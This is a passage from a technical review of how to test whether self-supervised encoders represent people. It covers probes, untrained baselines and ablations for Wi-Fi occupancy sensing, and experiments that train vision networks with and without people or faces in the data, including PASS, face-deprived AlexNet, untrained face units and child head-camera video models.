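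Their untrained baseline was unusually weak. Untrained networks often do much better, and some untrained image networks contain units that respond mostly to faces. In *When, Not How Much*, models with random weights already had substantial skill. Pretrained weights did better in 26 of 30 comparisons on average precision, a measure suited to rare events. All four exceptions came from Timer, a model for which random weights mostly did better. Random weights also vary from one draw to the next, so a single untrained network is an unreliable baseline. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares each of seven pretrained models with five randomly initialized copies, using the same preprocessing and frozen set-up for all.

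The size of the embedding also matters. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that with enough random features, a linear probe can read out almost any smooth property of the input. In a simulation, they turned a point's position in a square into 256 random waves and fed these to a small network. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered the position almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

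Where both scores are close to perfect, the untrained baseline can't show what training changed. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also run the prediction backwards, from the property to the embedding. If s is the property and ẑ(s) is the best linear prediction of the embedding from it, the score is

R²ᵣₑᵥ = 1 − E‖z − ẑ(s)‖² / E‖z − z̄‖²

where E is an average over recordings and z̄ the average embedding. The score is the share of the embedding's variation that the property explains. In the simulation it was about 0.2 for wide untrained networks. For networks trained to output the position it was 0.99, provided that the researchers penalized large weights, and 0.78 without the penalty. Six pretrained image models had more of this structure than random features would give, but the tested properties were far from dominating their embeddings.

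A low score on this backward test for occupancy would not be very surprising, because most of a Wi-Fi embedding may describe walls, furniture and hardware. The encoder could still have learned to represent people in the small part that remains. Kutluozen and colleagues treat a low score as ruling out only the strong claim that the property dominates the embedding. Their other advice, to train the probe under one set of conditions and test it under another, suits homes better.

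Training the probe on shuffled labels can check the procedure for mistakes. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) permutes the targets at random, trains the probe on them, repeats this ten times and averages the results. With shuffled occupancy labels, balanced accuracy on new homes should be near 50%. A clearly higher figure suggests a mistake, such as copies of test recordings in the training data.

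### Recognizing the home, the session or the hour

An encoder trained with a matching method can retain more information about who is carrying a phone than one trained on activity labels. Khaertdinov and Asteriadis (2023), in *Explaining, Analyzing, and Probing Representations of Self-Supervised Learning Models*, trained encoders on smartphone motion-sensor data with two matching methods. They then tested how well a linear probe could identify the person carrying the phone from a frozen embedding. On a dataset of 61 people, the probe reached an F-score of 75.9 out of 100 with one of the matching methods, compared with 59 for an encoder trained on activity labels. On a second dataset, of 30 people, the two matching methods gave 48.7 and 57.8, and the encoder trained on activity labels gave 6.9.

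Identity was clearly decodable, but the probe may have relied on how a phone sat in a pocket that day. The researchers cut their recordings into one-second windows, each of which shared half its readings with the next. For this probe, they divided all the windows at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so 96% of test windows (1 − 1/5²) had at least one direct neighbour in the training set. They also didn't test an untrained encoder for comparison, so it is unclear whether the matching methods added information about identity or the activity labels removed it.

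A test of identity has to use people from the probe's training data, but it should use recordings from new days, after the phone has been put back in the pocket or the router has been moved. Tests of presence and activity can use a stricter split. For activity, the same researchers trained a probe to distinguish repetitive, static and transitional movements, then tested it only on activities that were not in its training data. On the dataset of 61 people, the encoder that had done best at identity scored 40.0, not far above chance for three categories.

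Saeed and colleagues held out about 30% of the people, or roughly two of the six in the Wi-Fi data. All the Wi-Fi recordings came from one office, with the transmitter and receiver three metres apart. The result therefore shows that the encoder works for new people in a familiar room, but it could still fail in another office. A team that wants to claim its encoder works in new homes should keep all recordings of the test homes, including unlabelled ones, out of the encoder's training.

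Testing in a new home doesn't remove time of day as a confound, because people in most homes sleep at night and go out by day. The encoder's output can reveal the time even if the time isn't an input. For example, neighbours' radio traffic follows a daily rhythm and may disturb the readings. A classifier given only the hour shows how well time alone could predict what people are doing.

*Excess Separability* recommends a tougher version of this baseline for a different problem, detecting whether a language model was trained on a test's questions. It compares the probe with the best classifier built from superficial differences between questions that were in the training data and questions that weren't. For homes, such a classifier might use the hour, the day of the week and the amount of Wi-Fi traffic.

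*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that could also test whether an occupancy probe relies only on the time of day. The paper's probes predict whether copying one of a language model's internal states into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could score well by reading only the position. The control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between state and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels, by 0.284 in AUROC on average for one model and 0.263 for the other. For a model trained on Wi-Fi data, the equivalent control would shuffle occupancy labels among recordings from the same home and hour.

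### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, a team trains a probe to detect occupancy using labelled recordings from some homes and tests it on recordings from homes that were not used to train either the probe or the encoder. The team then builds a second test set from pairs of recordings made in the same home at the same hour on different days, one when somebody was home and one when nobody was.

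| What the classifier gets | Balanced accuracy, all test recordings | Balanced accuracy, pairs matched by hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant answer) | 50% | 50% |
| The hour | 71% | 50% |
| The raw signal | 63% | not tested |
| Embeddings from an untrained encoder | 66% | 61% |
| Embeddings from the trained encoder | 84% | 75% |

The 84% is far above 50%, so occupancy can be decoded in new homes. The raw signal gives only 63%, which is 21 points lower, so the encoder makes occupancy easier to decode. The untrained encoder reaches 66%, so three of those points come from the architecture and the other 18 come from training.

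These 18 points may not all be about people, since the hour alone gives 71%. An embedding that contained only the hour shouldn't do much better than 71%, so the trained embedding's 84% means that it contains something else too. But training may not have added that something else. An untrained encoder also preserves a weak signal from people's bodies, and the trained encoder could reach 84% by combining that signal with what it learned about the time of day.

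The matched pairs exclude this explanation. Both recordings in a pair come from the same hour, so predicting occupancy from the clock alone is only 50% accurate. The untrained encoder scores 61%, so some trace of occupancy gets through without training. The trained encoder scores 75%, so training made occupancy 14 points easier to read, beyond anything the hour reveals. The nine points between 84% and 75% do not exactly measure the clock's contribution, because matched pairs can come only from hours when the home was sometimes occupied and sometimes empty. There may be few from three in the morning, for example.

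The uncertainty in the 14-point difference depends on the number of homes. In a matched test with 12 homes and 1,000 recordings from each, the standard error of the 75% accuracy would be about 0.4 points if all 12,000 recordings were independent. But recordings from the same home resemble each other. If accuracy varies between homes with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 10/√12, or about 2.9 points. The team should calculate the difference between the encoders for each home and check whether it is consistently positive.

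Even a solid difference could have other explanations. Televisions are on when people are home, and their Wi-Fi traffic may affect the readings, so the team should also record an empty home with the television running and, if possible, a dog inside. The encoder also may not have needed people in its training data, because it could learn from recordings of empty rooms to suppress hardware noise, which would make bodies stand out later. Comparing it with an encoder trained only on empty rooms would test that. None of the figures in the table shows that the network uses occupancy to fill the gaps in its recordings.

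### Searching with fewer labels

A probe needs many labelled examples, and it can find only what the researchers thought to label. In clustering, an algorithm first sorts the embeddings into groups of similar ones, and people then label a few examples from each group. With 20 groups and ten examples from each, 200 labels are enough for a first impression.

If clustering the embeddings produces a group that contains almost only occupied homes, this is in one way stronger evidence than a successful probe, because no labels were used to draw the boundary. But clustering fails easily. If differences between homes or devices account for most of the variation, the groups may follow those instead, and occupancy may appear only as a small difference within each group. Subtracting each home's average embedding before clustering can help.

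A sparse autoencoder is better at finding such small differences. It is a separate network, trained without labels on the embeddings of the frozen encoder, and it splits each embedding into features that people can try to interpret separately. It first turns the embedding z into a much longer list of numbers a, none of them negative, and then rebuilds z from that list through a matrix D. Training makes the following sum small:

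‖z − Da‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term favors an accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, so most entries of a stay at zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An embedding of 256 numbers might become a list of 4,096 features with 20 active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one thing, even if the embedding encodes more properties than it has numbers. To find out what a feature stands for, they look at the recordings in which it is most active and check what those have in common, such as somebody walking.

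There may be no single feature for "a person is home". Occupancy may be spread over separate features for a person in the kitchen and a person in bed, and a different λ may split it differently. A feature can also match the labels by chance. If 4,096 features are each on or off at random with equal probability, each matches the labels on ten recordings with probability 1/1,024, so about four would match perfectly by luck. The team should choose a feature using some homes, test it on others, and run the same search on an untrained encoder. A feature that passes these checks is still only evidence that occupancy is decodable and learned.

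### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses occupancy, the team can remove it and check whether the network's predictions get worse. The probe provides a starting point, since its weights w define a direction in the space of embeddings. With u as that direction scaled to length 1, the edited embedding is

z′ = z − ((z − z̄) · u) u

Every recording now has the average value along u and keeps its own values in all other directions, so the original probe gives the same answer for all of them. The team then passes z′ to the part of the network that fills the gaps and calculates how much its loss rises, L(z′) − L(z). This is the same loss used in training, and it doesn't use occupancy labels.

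*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) argues that the edit should reduce the information about people available to every probe that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the network, because researchers don't know how the network reads the embedding. The edit should also leave the embedding otherwise unchanged. In practice, the team trains a new probe on the edited embeddings. If it still detects people, the team removes its direction too, and repeats this until new probes do no better than chance.

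Each round makes the other requirement harder to meet. Harding's example is a language model that has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "the man with the children". The model may represent both which nouns are singular and how the sentence is structured, and an edit aimed at one could damage the other. In a home, the direction that encodes occupancy may also encode signal strength or the time of day. The team should therefore also remove other directions with the same amount of variation and compare how much each removal raises the loss. If the network uses occupancy, removing its direction should raise the loss more than the other removals do, and most of the increase should be in gaps during which somebody was moving.

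A null result is also hard to interpret. The network may hold the same information in another layer, or the team may have edited the wrong place. Luo and colleagues' encoder averages 580 lists of numbers into one embedding for the probe, but in models of this type the predictor usually works with the separate lists. If this one does too, editing the average would not change its predictions, even if the network relied heavily on occupancy.

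Replacing the information gives more specific evidence than removing it. If the team changes the pattern for "empty" into the pattern for "occupied", the network should fill the gap with the fluctuations that a body causes. Damaging the embedding would raise the loss but would be unlikely to produce these fluctuations. Balcells et al. and Ehrlich et al. made such replacements on sequences of symbols.

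Replacing a sensor's readings with noise can test whether a model depends on that sensor. Khaertdinov and Asteriadis did this with accelerometer readings in both training and testing. On their larger dataset, the F-score for recognizing activities fell from about 81 to 65 for one of the matching methods, so activity recognition depended on the accelerometer. The experiment can't show whether the network relied on any particular property of the person carrying the sensor.

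### Information, use and error

Philosophers usually don't say that a network represents something just because a probe can read it out of the network. Baker and colleagues point out that on the most permissive view, any state that depends on something in the world represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. Harding proposes three criteria for a network to represent a property: its activations carry information about the property, the network uses this information for its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property.

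A probe can establish information, and its loss even gives a minimum amount. Let H(S) be the uncertainty about occupancy before anyone looks at the embedding, and L_probe the probe's average log loss on new recordings, both in bits. Then

I(S; z) ≥ H(S) − L_probe

If homes are occupied half the time, the entropy of occupancy, H(S), is 1 bit, so a probe that predicts occupancy from the embedding with a loss of 0.6 bits shows that the embedding carries at least 0.4 bits about occupancy. Removing or replacing this information tests whether the network uses it. How to interpret the error that remains depends on the network's task.

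Baker and colleagues illustrate this with electrical outlets that look like faces. If a brain area responds to these outlets exactly as it does to faces, we could say that it wrongly represents them as faces, or that it correctly represents "a face or something like a face". We can't choose between these descriptions from information alone. If the area's function is to help identify other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake.

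A self-supervised network is trained to predict hidden readings. The cat from the previous section affects the motion sensor exactly as a resident would, so a network that treats the cat as a resident predicts the readings just as well and makes no error at its task. On Harding's criteria, the network represents "something that moves is here" and not "a person is here". To support the stronger description, the team would have to find cases where treating something else as a person makes the predictions worse. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might activate the network's internal pattern for a walking person, causing the network to wrongly predict the rhythm of footsteps. If replacing that pattern with the one for an empty room improved the prediction, the pattern would have misrepresented the vacuum cleaner as a person.

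An untrained encoder can't make errors in this sense. Harding draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which a system's task is something it does robustly because selection or learning has stabilized that behavior. Random weights have no such history, although they may carry plenty of information.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts versions of Harding's criteria for information and use but rejects her criterion for error. It also objects to tying a representation to a single task, because that makes claims about what a network represents much less general. Harding presents her criteria as building blocks for a theory, not strict requirements. The error criterion is worth keeping in a test on sensor data, even if it isn't part of the definition of representation. A network could pass the tests for information and use with a pattern that means "something warm-blooded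 is moving", and only its mistakes would show whether "person" is a better description.

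## Experiments that remove people from the training data

A probe for people can succeed even on an encoder whose training data contained none. To measure how much the people in the data matter, researchers therefore train one encoder with them and another without, then give both the same test. Most of these experiments use images, where people are easy to find and filter out. The main ones date from 2021 to 2024 and use networks that are small by today's standards.

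### Photographs without people

Photographs from the internet often show people who never agreed to appear in a training set. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) asked whether developers could do without such photographs. They started with 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and filtered them in four steps.

1. They kept the 17 million pictures with a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, and removed corrupted and single-colour files, which left 10 million.
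2. They ran a face detector and a person detector and deleted every picture in which either found something, which left 6 million.
3. They allowed at most 80 pictures per photographer and drew a random sample.
4. Paid annotators searched the sample for people, body parts and personal information. They flagged about 2% of the pictures, mostly because of car licence plates.

The resulting collection, PASS, has about 1.4 million pictures. The researchers checked two samples of 1,000 pictures each and found two minor cases that the annotators had missed. At that rate, the annotators would have missed more than a thousand cases in the whole collection, so PASS is very nearly, but probably not entirely, free of people.

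The team trained encoders on PASS with four self-supervised methods, all forms of matching: MoCo-v2, its variant MoCo-v2-CLD, SwAV and DINO. For comparison, the team also used MoCo-v2 to train encoders on three other collections. The first was ImageNet, a standard set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of these photographs happen to show people. The second was ImageNet without the pictures in which the detectors found people, and the third was Places, a set of photographs of scenes.

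Two of the tests were about people. In person detection, the system draws a box around each person in a photograph. In dense pose estimation, it matches the visible points of a person's body to points on a three-dimensional model of the body's surface. Both tests use average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a system finds more people and locates them more exactly, and falls when it makes false detections.

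| Photographs used to train the encoder | Dense pose | Person detection |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.0 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet without people | 64.8 | 55.4 |
| Places | 64.9 | 55.9 |
| PASS | 64.9 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet, trained with category labels | 64.4 | 54.9 |

Removing people from the training photographs made no measurable difference to performance on either task. The team had the resources for only one training run per collection, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

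Both tests used fine-tuning, which changed the PASS encoder itself, so the results don't show that it already represented people. For dense pose, it was fine-tuned on 32,000 labelled photographs containing 99,000 people before it was tested. The scores measure how well pretraining prepared the encoder to learn about people, and photographs of empty streets, animals and furniture prepared it as well as ImageNet did.

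Another test required networks to locate keypoints on the human body, such as elbows and knees. With all the available labels, a network that starts from random weights does almost as well as a pretrained one, so Asano and colleagues used only 5% of the labels, or about 2,000 annotations in 1,000 photographs. The network with random starting weights scored 25.9, the PASS encoder 40.0, and an encoder trained on ImageNet with category labels 39.7. Pretraining on photographs without people thus added about 14 points on a task about human bodies. The PASS and ImageNet scores are harder to compare, because those encoders differ in training method as well as in photographs.

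One of the tests with a frozen encoder gives weak evidence that having people in the training data helps. The team trained a simple classifier on four labelled photographs for each of 20 categories, one of which was "person". It scored 64.9 with an encoder trained on ImageNet and 61.9 with one trained on ImageNet without people. PASS scored 57.6, and an unfiltered version of PASS, with people in 57% of its pictures, scored 59.8. Removing people therefore lowered the score by two to three points. But the score is an average over all 20 categories, and deleting pictures of people also deletes the other objects in them, such as bicycles and sofas, so the loss may have little to do with recognizing people.

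### Videos with the people painted out

Action recognition seems harder to learn without people in the training data. Zhong, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans*, took 150,000 video clips of human actions, such as sports and household tasks. One network outlined the people in every frame, and another painted plausible background over them. The team then trained an encoder to reconstruct hidden parts of the edited clips.

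After this training, a linear probe averaged 47.9% accuracy on six sets of real action videos, compared with 48.4% when the encoder was trained on the original clips. With fine-tuning, the figures were 67.0% and 68.1%.

Between the reconstruction training and these tests, however, the team trained the encoder to classify actions, using labels, on the emptied clips and an equal number of computer-generated clips of virtual humans. The virtual humans probably contributed a lot. On videos filmed from drones, the encoder trained without real people scored 19.3% and the one trained with them scored 13.9%, but an encoder trained only on virtual humans scored 20.6%. The encoder trained on real people did better on the two sets where the background most often reveals the action. The experiment shows that virtual humans and empty scenes together can nearly replace recordings of real people, but not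 how much an encoder would learn about actions from the empty scenes alone.

The clips with people removed also contain more information about people than PASS does. Removing the rider from a cycling clip, for example, leaves a bicycle that still moves along the road and leans into the bends.

### Networks trained without faces

Psychologists have run similar experiments to find out whether recognizing faces requires experience with faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that passes a picture through five layers of filters before it assigns a category. They removed pictures with faces from ImageNet, first with a face detector and then by having two people check the rest. A picture was removed if either person saw a human, primate or cartoon face in it, but pictures of bodies without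 a visible face could stay. The team then dropped categories that had become too small, which left 662,619 pictures in 736 categories.

The network learned from object labels, so its training wasn't self-supervised. The experiment is still relevant to whether exposure to people is necessary, because the pictures showed no faces and no label referred to them.

The researchers then trained a new classifier on the output of the last filter layer, once to sort pictures into 204 kinds of objects plus faces, and once to identify 133 individuals. They did the same with an ordinary AlexNet trained on all of ImageNet.

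| | Trained without faces | Ordinary AlexNet | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces correctly categorized as faces | 86.5% | 93.9% | 0.49% |
| Correct person out of 133 | 69.3% | 65.9% | 0.75% |
| Face-selective channels in the last filter layer | 2 | 4 | |
| Their response to faces, relative to the next-strongest category | 1.29 | 3.63 | |

The network trained without faces missed 13.5% of the test faces, and the ordinary one missed 6.1%. With about 930 test faces, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to the choice of photographs, although Xu and colleagues describe the deprived network's performance as not significantly impaired. A newer network, ResNet-18, showed a smaller gap in the same direction, missing 7.1% when trained without faces and 4.0% when trained with them.

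More surprisingly, the network trained without faces was better at telling individuals apart. Xu and colleagues found a possible reason: the ordinary network's activations for different faces are more like one another and less like its activations for objects, which makes it easier to recognize a face as a face but harder to tell two faces apart. ResNet-18 also did better when trained without faces, scoring 65.3% compared with 59.8% for the ordinary version. However, the face-free training set also had about half as many pictures as ImageNet and about three-quarters as many categories, and either difference could have affected the accuracy.

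The classifier was also much more complex than a simple probe. It connected 43,264 inputs to 4,096 hidden units, which requires about 177 million weights, and it learned to identify individuals from 250 labelled photographs of each person. A classifier this powerful may itself have learned much of what was needed to tell people apart, and the researchers didn't test it on an untrained AlexNet. Their result shows that a network trained on objects preserves enough information to distinguish people, but it doesn't show how much the training on objects contributed.

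Zhao, Chen and colleagues later retrained only the last layer of five other networks in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024). Their first test is doubtful. It used published ImageNet weights that they describe as free of human faces, but Xu and colleagues had taken weights from the same software library, PyTorch, for the network that did have experience with faces. For the second, better test, eight assistants removed people from Caltech-256, a collection of pictures in 256 categories, and the team trained networks on the remaining pictures, once with animals and once without.

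Both versions learned to separate faces from objects with high accuracy, and removing animals lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. However, the networks trained without people or animals misclassified between 24% and 41% of object pictures from a different collection as faces. The face and object pictures used to retrain the last layer also came from different collections, so the layer may have partly learned to tell those collections apart, which makes the high accuracy weaker evidence about faces.

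### Upside-down faces

People find upside-down faces much harder to recognize, and psychologists often treat this inversion effect as a sign of specialized face processing. Xu and colleagues found the effect in the ordinary AlexNet, whose face channels responded more strongly to upright faces. They didn't find it in the network trained without faces, and concluded that this network processes faces much like other objects.

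Zhao and colleagues did find an inversion effect in most of their networks, even when the original training data contained no people or animals. The two results may be compatible. Zhao and colleagues measured how accurately their networks classified faces after training the last layer on thousands of labelled faces, presumably mostly upright. Xu and colleagues measured how existing channels responded to only 20 faces. A missing inversion effect in such a small test is weak evidence that the network lacked experience with faces, especially since the effect can also appear in untrained networks.

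### Face units in untrained networks

This last finding comes from *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave 100 copies of AlexNet random weights and showed them pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They searched the last filter layer for units (single filters at single positions) that responded more strongly to faces than to any other category. On average, they found about 250 among the layer's 43,264 units in each network.

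Searching that many units will turn up some that match by luck, but these units also responded more strongly to faces in new sets of pictures, and scrambling a face weakened their response. A classifier given only the face-selective units detected faces about as well as one given the whole layer.

Besides face units, Baek and colleagues found units in the untrained network that were selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, such as the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Categories whose pictures produced more similar responses in the network tended to have more selective units. Random filters apparently respond to simple arrangements of light and dark, some of which happen to fit a face. An untrained network can therefore have "face units" in the sense that neuroscientists use for brain cells, although nothing about people has influenced it.

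The team then trained the network on three sets of pictures. Training on 500 ImageNet categories without recognizable faces made the face units less selective than they had been with random weights and worse at detecting faces. Adding a category of face pictures to ImageNet had the opposite effects. Training on the original ImageNet, in which faces appear but have no label of their own, also lowered selectivity. The improvement after adding faces may therefore depend on the label as much as on the pictures. The added pictures also came from the set the researchers used to test for face selectivity, which probably helped.

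Xu and colleagues' network performed very well after training without faces, whereas the same kind of training made detection worse in Baek and colleagues' study. The classifiers' inputs may explain the difference. Baek and colleagues' classifier received only the face-selective units, which training can put to other uses, while Xu and colleagues' classifier received the whole layer. A layer can still carry information about faces after individual units have lost it.

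### Monkeys that grew up without seeing faces

These network experiments follow earlier ones on monkeys. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Sugita, in which monkeys that had never seen a face could still tell faces from objects and one face from another.

Another team, which included Arcaro and Livingstone, raised macaques for a year while the keepers wore masks and dividers hid the other monkeys. The animals could still see the keepers' hands and bodies, and could hear and smell other monkeys. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) reports that brain scans showed none of the usual patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces, though patches for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in the normal places. When the monkeys later saw faces, face patches appeared but never became as strong as in other monkeys.

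Without experience of faces, both monkeys and networks keep some ability to tell faces apart, but they develop less specialized mechanisms for it. The monkeys might have inherited their ability through evolution, but AlexNet has no evolved mechanism for distinguishing faces.

Normal monkeys prefer to look at faces, but Arcaro and Livingstone's monkeys, raised without seeing faces, preferred to look at hands. If such monkeys can also distinguish faces, as Sugita's could, then an animal can have information about faces that has little effect on its behavior. This is only suggestive, because the two findings come from different animals, but it matches the distinction between information that can be decoded from a system and information the system uses.

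### Why general features can be enough

Xu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on objects learns so many visual features that some combination of them will also work for faces. To distinguish clocks from plates, a network needs features for curves, textures and the positions of parts. Faces differ in these ways too, such as in the curve of the jaw, the texture of the hair and the distance between the eyes. An encoder that keeps such differences to tell objects apart will also keep many of them in photographs of people.

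A classifier trained on 250 labelled photographs of Anna and 250 of Maria can learn which combinations of the encoder's features belong to which woman. The encoder only has to give photographs of the two women different embeddings, which it can do without a representation of Anna or of people in general.

This explanation also fits the results from PASS, where photographs without people prepared a network to find elbows and knees. It is still partly a guess, because none of these experiments identified the features the classifiers relied on.

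A successful probe for people doesn't prove that the encoder's training data contained people. Beating an untrained encoder doesn't prove it either, because training also produces general features. Researchers can separate the effect of general features from the effect of people in the data by training another encoder on similar data without people. The difference in probe performance between the untrained encoder and the one trained without people measures the first effect, and the difference between the one trained without people and the original measures the second.

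On the image tasks where researchers have made these comparisons, the first gap is usually the larger one. In the keypoint test, it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. This may not hold for other sensors, because a photograph of a city without people still contains thousands of shapes and textures, while a Wi-Fi recording of an empty room may contain little except noise and hardware effects.

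Anyone with the encoder and some labelled photographs can therefore still train a classifier to recognize individuals, even if people were filtered out of the encoder's training data. Results from Xu and colleagues' network suggest that the filtering may make this slightly easier.

### What exposure to people adds

Seeing people during training does change a network. Xu and colleagues' ordinary AlexNet missed fewer faces than the one trained without faces. It also separated faces more clearly from objects, which could help a probe trained on few labels.

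Developers now deliberately train models for tasks about people on images of people. *Human-JEPA* (2026) describes one such model, Sapiens, which was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of hundreds of millions of these images. One reason to specialize, according to *CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks* (2026), is that general methods such as DINO tend not to produce embeddings that work equally well for recognizing individuals, outlining body parts and estimating traits such as age. This suggests that people in the data help more with demanding tasks than with the ones Asano and colleagues tested. But models like Sapiens also use more data and larger networks than the PASS experiments did, so we can't tell how much of their success comes from the people in the images.

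Exposure to people probably matters most for a model's own predictions, which these experiments hardly tested. Asano and colleagues used methods that never produce the hidden part of a picture. A network trained by reconstruction does, so researchers could cover half of a face and see what the network fills in. A network trained on photographs of people should add a second eye at the right height. One trained on PASS might too, because the filter left animals in. But if the picture shows someone holding out a hand to a stranger, nothing in PASS would help the network predict that the stranger will shake it.

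## Unlabelled images, video and laser scans in which people appear

A network trained on photographs without people still learns features that help a classifier find elbows or tell two faces apart. Most collections of images and video do show people, and a network trained on them could learn more. It might come to treat faces or bodies as a category even though no one has labelled them. If it is trained to forecast, it might also learn how people move and what they tend to do next.

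### A face unit without face labels

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels showing which pictures contained one. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 machines. Each of the network's three stages filtered small regions of the picture, pooled neighbouring filters to reduce the effect of small shifts, and evened out local contrast.

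After training the network, the researchers used each of its units in turn as a face detector. If the unit's output was above a threshold, they counted the picture as a face. The test set had 37,000 pictures, about a third of them faces. They repeated the test for human bodies with a second set of pictures.

| Detector | Faces | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
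| Best unit of the network with random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as templates | 74.0% | 68.1% |
| Best unit of the trained network | 81.7% | 76.7% |

The researchers used the labelled test pictures to choose the best unit and its threshold, which inflates the scores. But they did the same for the network with random weights, so the gap of almost 15 points for faces is a fair measure of what training added. The face unit kept responding when they shifted, enlarged or turned the faces, although they tested only ten faces for each change.

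The result for bodies is in a way more convincing than the famous one for faces. The face pictures came from one collection and the other pictures from ImageNet, so a unit could score well partly by telling the two collections apart. A simple template reached 74% on faces, which suggests that they were easy to pick out by their layout. For bodies, all the pictures came from a single benchmark for detecting pedestrians, where templates hardly worked. The trained unit scored almost nine points higher than the templates.

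Le and colleagues then removed every training picture in which a face detector found a face, and trained the network again. The best unit now reached only 72.5%, so 9.2 of the 14.7 points that training had added depended on having faces in the data. In later experiments with whole embeddings, such as those on PASS, most of the improvement came from general features. This is probably because a probe can combine many general features into a face detector, whereas a single unit must already contain the combination. Training seems to produce such a unit only when the data include faces, though they don't need to be very common. The face detector found them in fewer than 3% of random patches from the training frames.

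Other training targets can also produce units that respond to people. *Learning Sight from Sound* (2017) describes a network trained on video frames, with the ambient sound as its target instead of human labels. It reports that many of the network's object-selective units responded to people, including adults, babies and crowds. People talk, so detecting them helps a network relate a picture to its sound.

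### Cameras worn by small children

Le and colleagues thought their result made it possible, at least in principle, that a baby learns to group faces just by seeing many of them. But YouTube frames are a poor stand-in for what a baby sees. SAYCam is a better one. It contains roughly 500 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for an hour or two a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months.

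In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained a separate network on each child's video. They cut the video into episodes of 288 seconds and trained the network to identify which episode a frame came from. They then froze the network and trained a linear probe on 58,000 frames from one child, known as S, using 26 labels such as "cat", "chair", "hand" and "foot".

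The test most relevant to people was telling frames labelled "hand" from frames labelled "foot", which is hard because many frames show both. The network trained on S's video did about as well as one trained on ImageNet with category labels. In the full test with 26 labels, an untrained network generally did poorly, while the networks trained on the other two children's video did well on S's frames. The encoders had therefore learned something that carried over to another child's home. The researchers trained and tested the probe on frames from the same child, so the results don't show whether the probe would carry over too.

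It is a little surprising that hands were readable, because they appear in nearly every episode and so barely help to tell one episode from another. Perhaps the network learned general features of shape and texture that happen to separate hands from feet, much as the networks trained without people did. Many of these hands and feet were presumably the child's own, so the test provides little evidence about how the network represents other people.

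The labels came from notes on what S was looking at, and the two most frequent were "mom" and "book". Orhan and colleagues removed both because they had far more frames than the rest and would have unbalanced the test. That was reasonable for a study of object categories, but as a result the test left out the person the child looked at most.

They also found that most single features were not very selective for any one category, and that the information was spread over many of the 1,280 numbers in the embedding. Anyone who searched this network for a "hand unit", as Le and colleagues searched theirs for a face unit, might have wrongly concluded that it had learned nothing about hands.

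In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used larger networks and newer methods, including DINO, and compared several sources of training data. They tested each encoder on nine tasks and reported its scores as a percentage of those of an encoder trained on all of ImageNet without labels.

| Training data | Average relative score |
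|---|---|
| ImageNet | 100 |
| YouTube clips of human actions, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Head cameras worn by adults, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |

The gap between 69.7 and 18.6 shows that training on one child's video helped a great deal. But the tasks cover objects, places and general image segmentation, so the average doesn't measure how much of the gain was about people. One of the few results on a body part is again about feet. A linear classifier trained only to tell which frames contained a foot could also be used to highlight the foot within the frame, because the encoder had preserved information about where things were.

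The same study also trained networks to complete pictures, which tests a model's own predictions instead of a probe's. Given the top half of a picture, a network trained on S usually continued the colours, textures and rough outlines correctly, but it couldn't draw plausible legs for a dog. We can't assume that it had learned to represent human legs any better.

### A hand that pushes things

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained the most recent of these models, the Zero-shot World Model, on 868 hours of video from 34 children (*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*). The model receives one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches in a later frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds after the first, and predicts the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the model needs the visible patches of the later frame only to work out what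 has moved.

This lets researchers test the network without a probe. To find out where an object ends, they shift one small patch of it in the second frame and see which other parts of the picture the network moves along with it. Shifting a patch on somebody's sleeve could reveal the outline of the whole arm or body, although the network would have no label for it. On a benchmark of all kinds of objects, the method did about as well as several systems trained on large sets of hand-drawn outlines.

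One test involved people directly, using pairs of frames in which a hand moves one or two objects, for example by pushing one into another or pulling away an object's support. The network received the first frame, the patches that show where the hand ends up, and a few border patches to indicate that the camera had not moved, and had to predict what happened to the objects. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. The network got nearly all cases right in almost every category, and a version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well.

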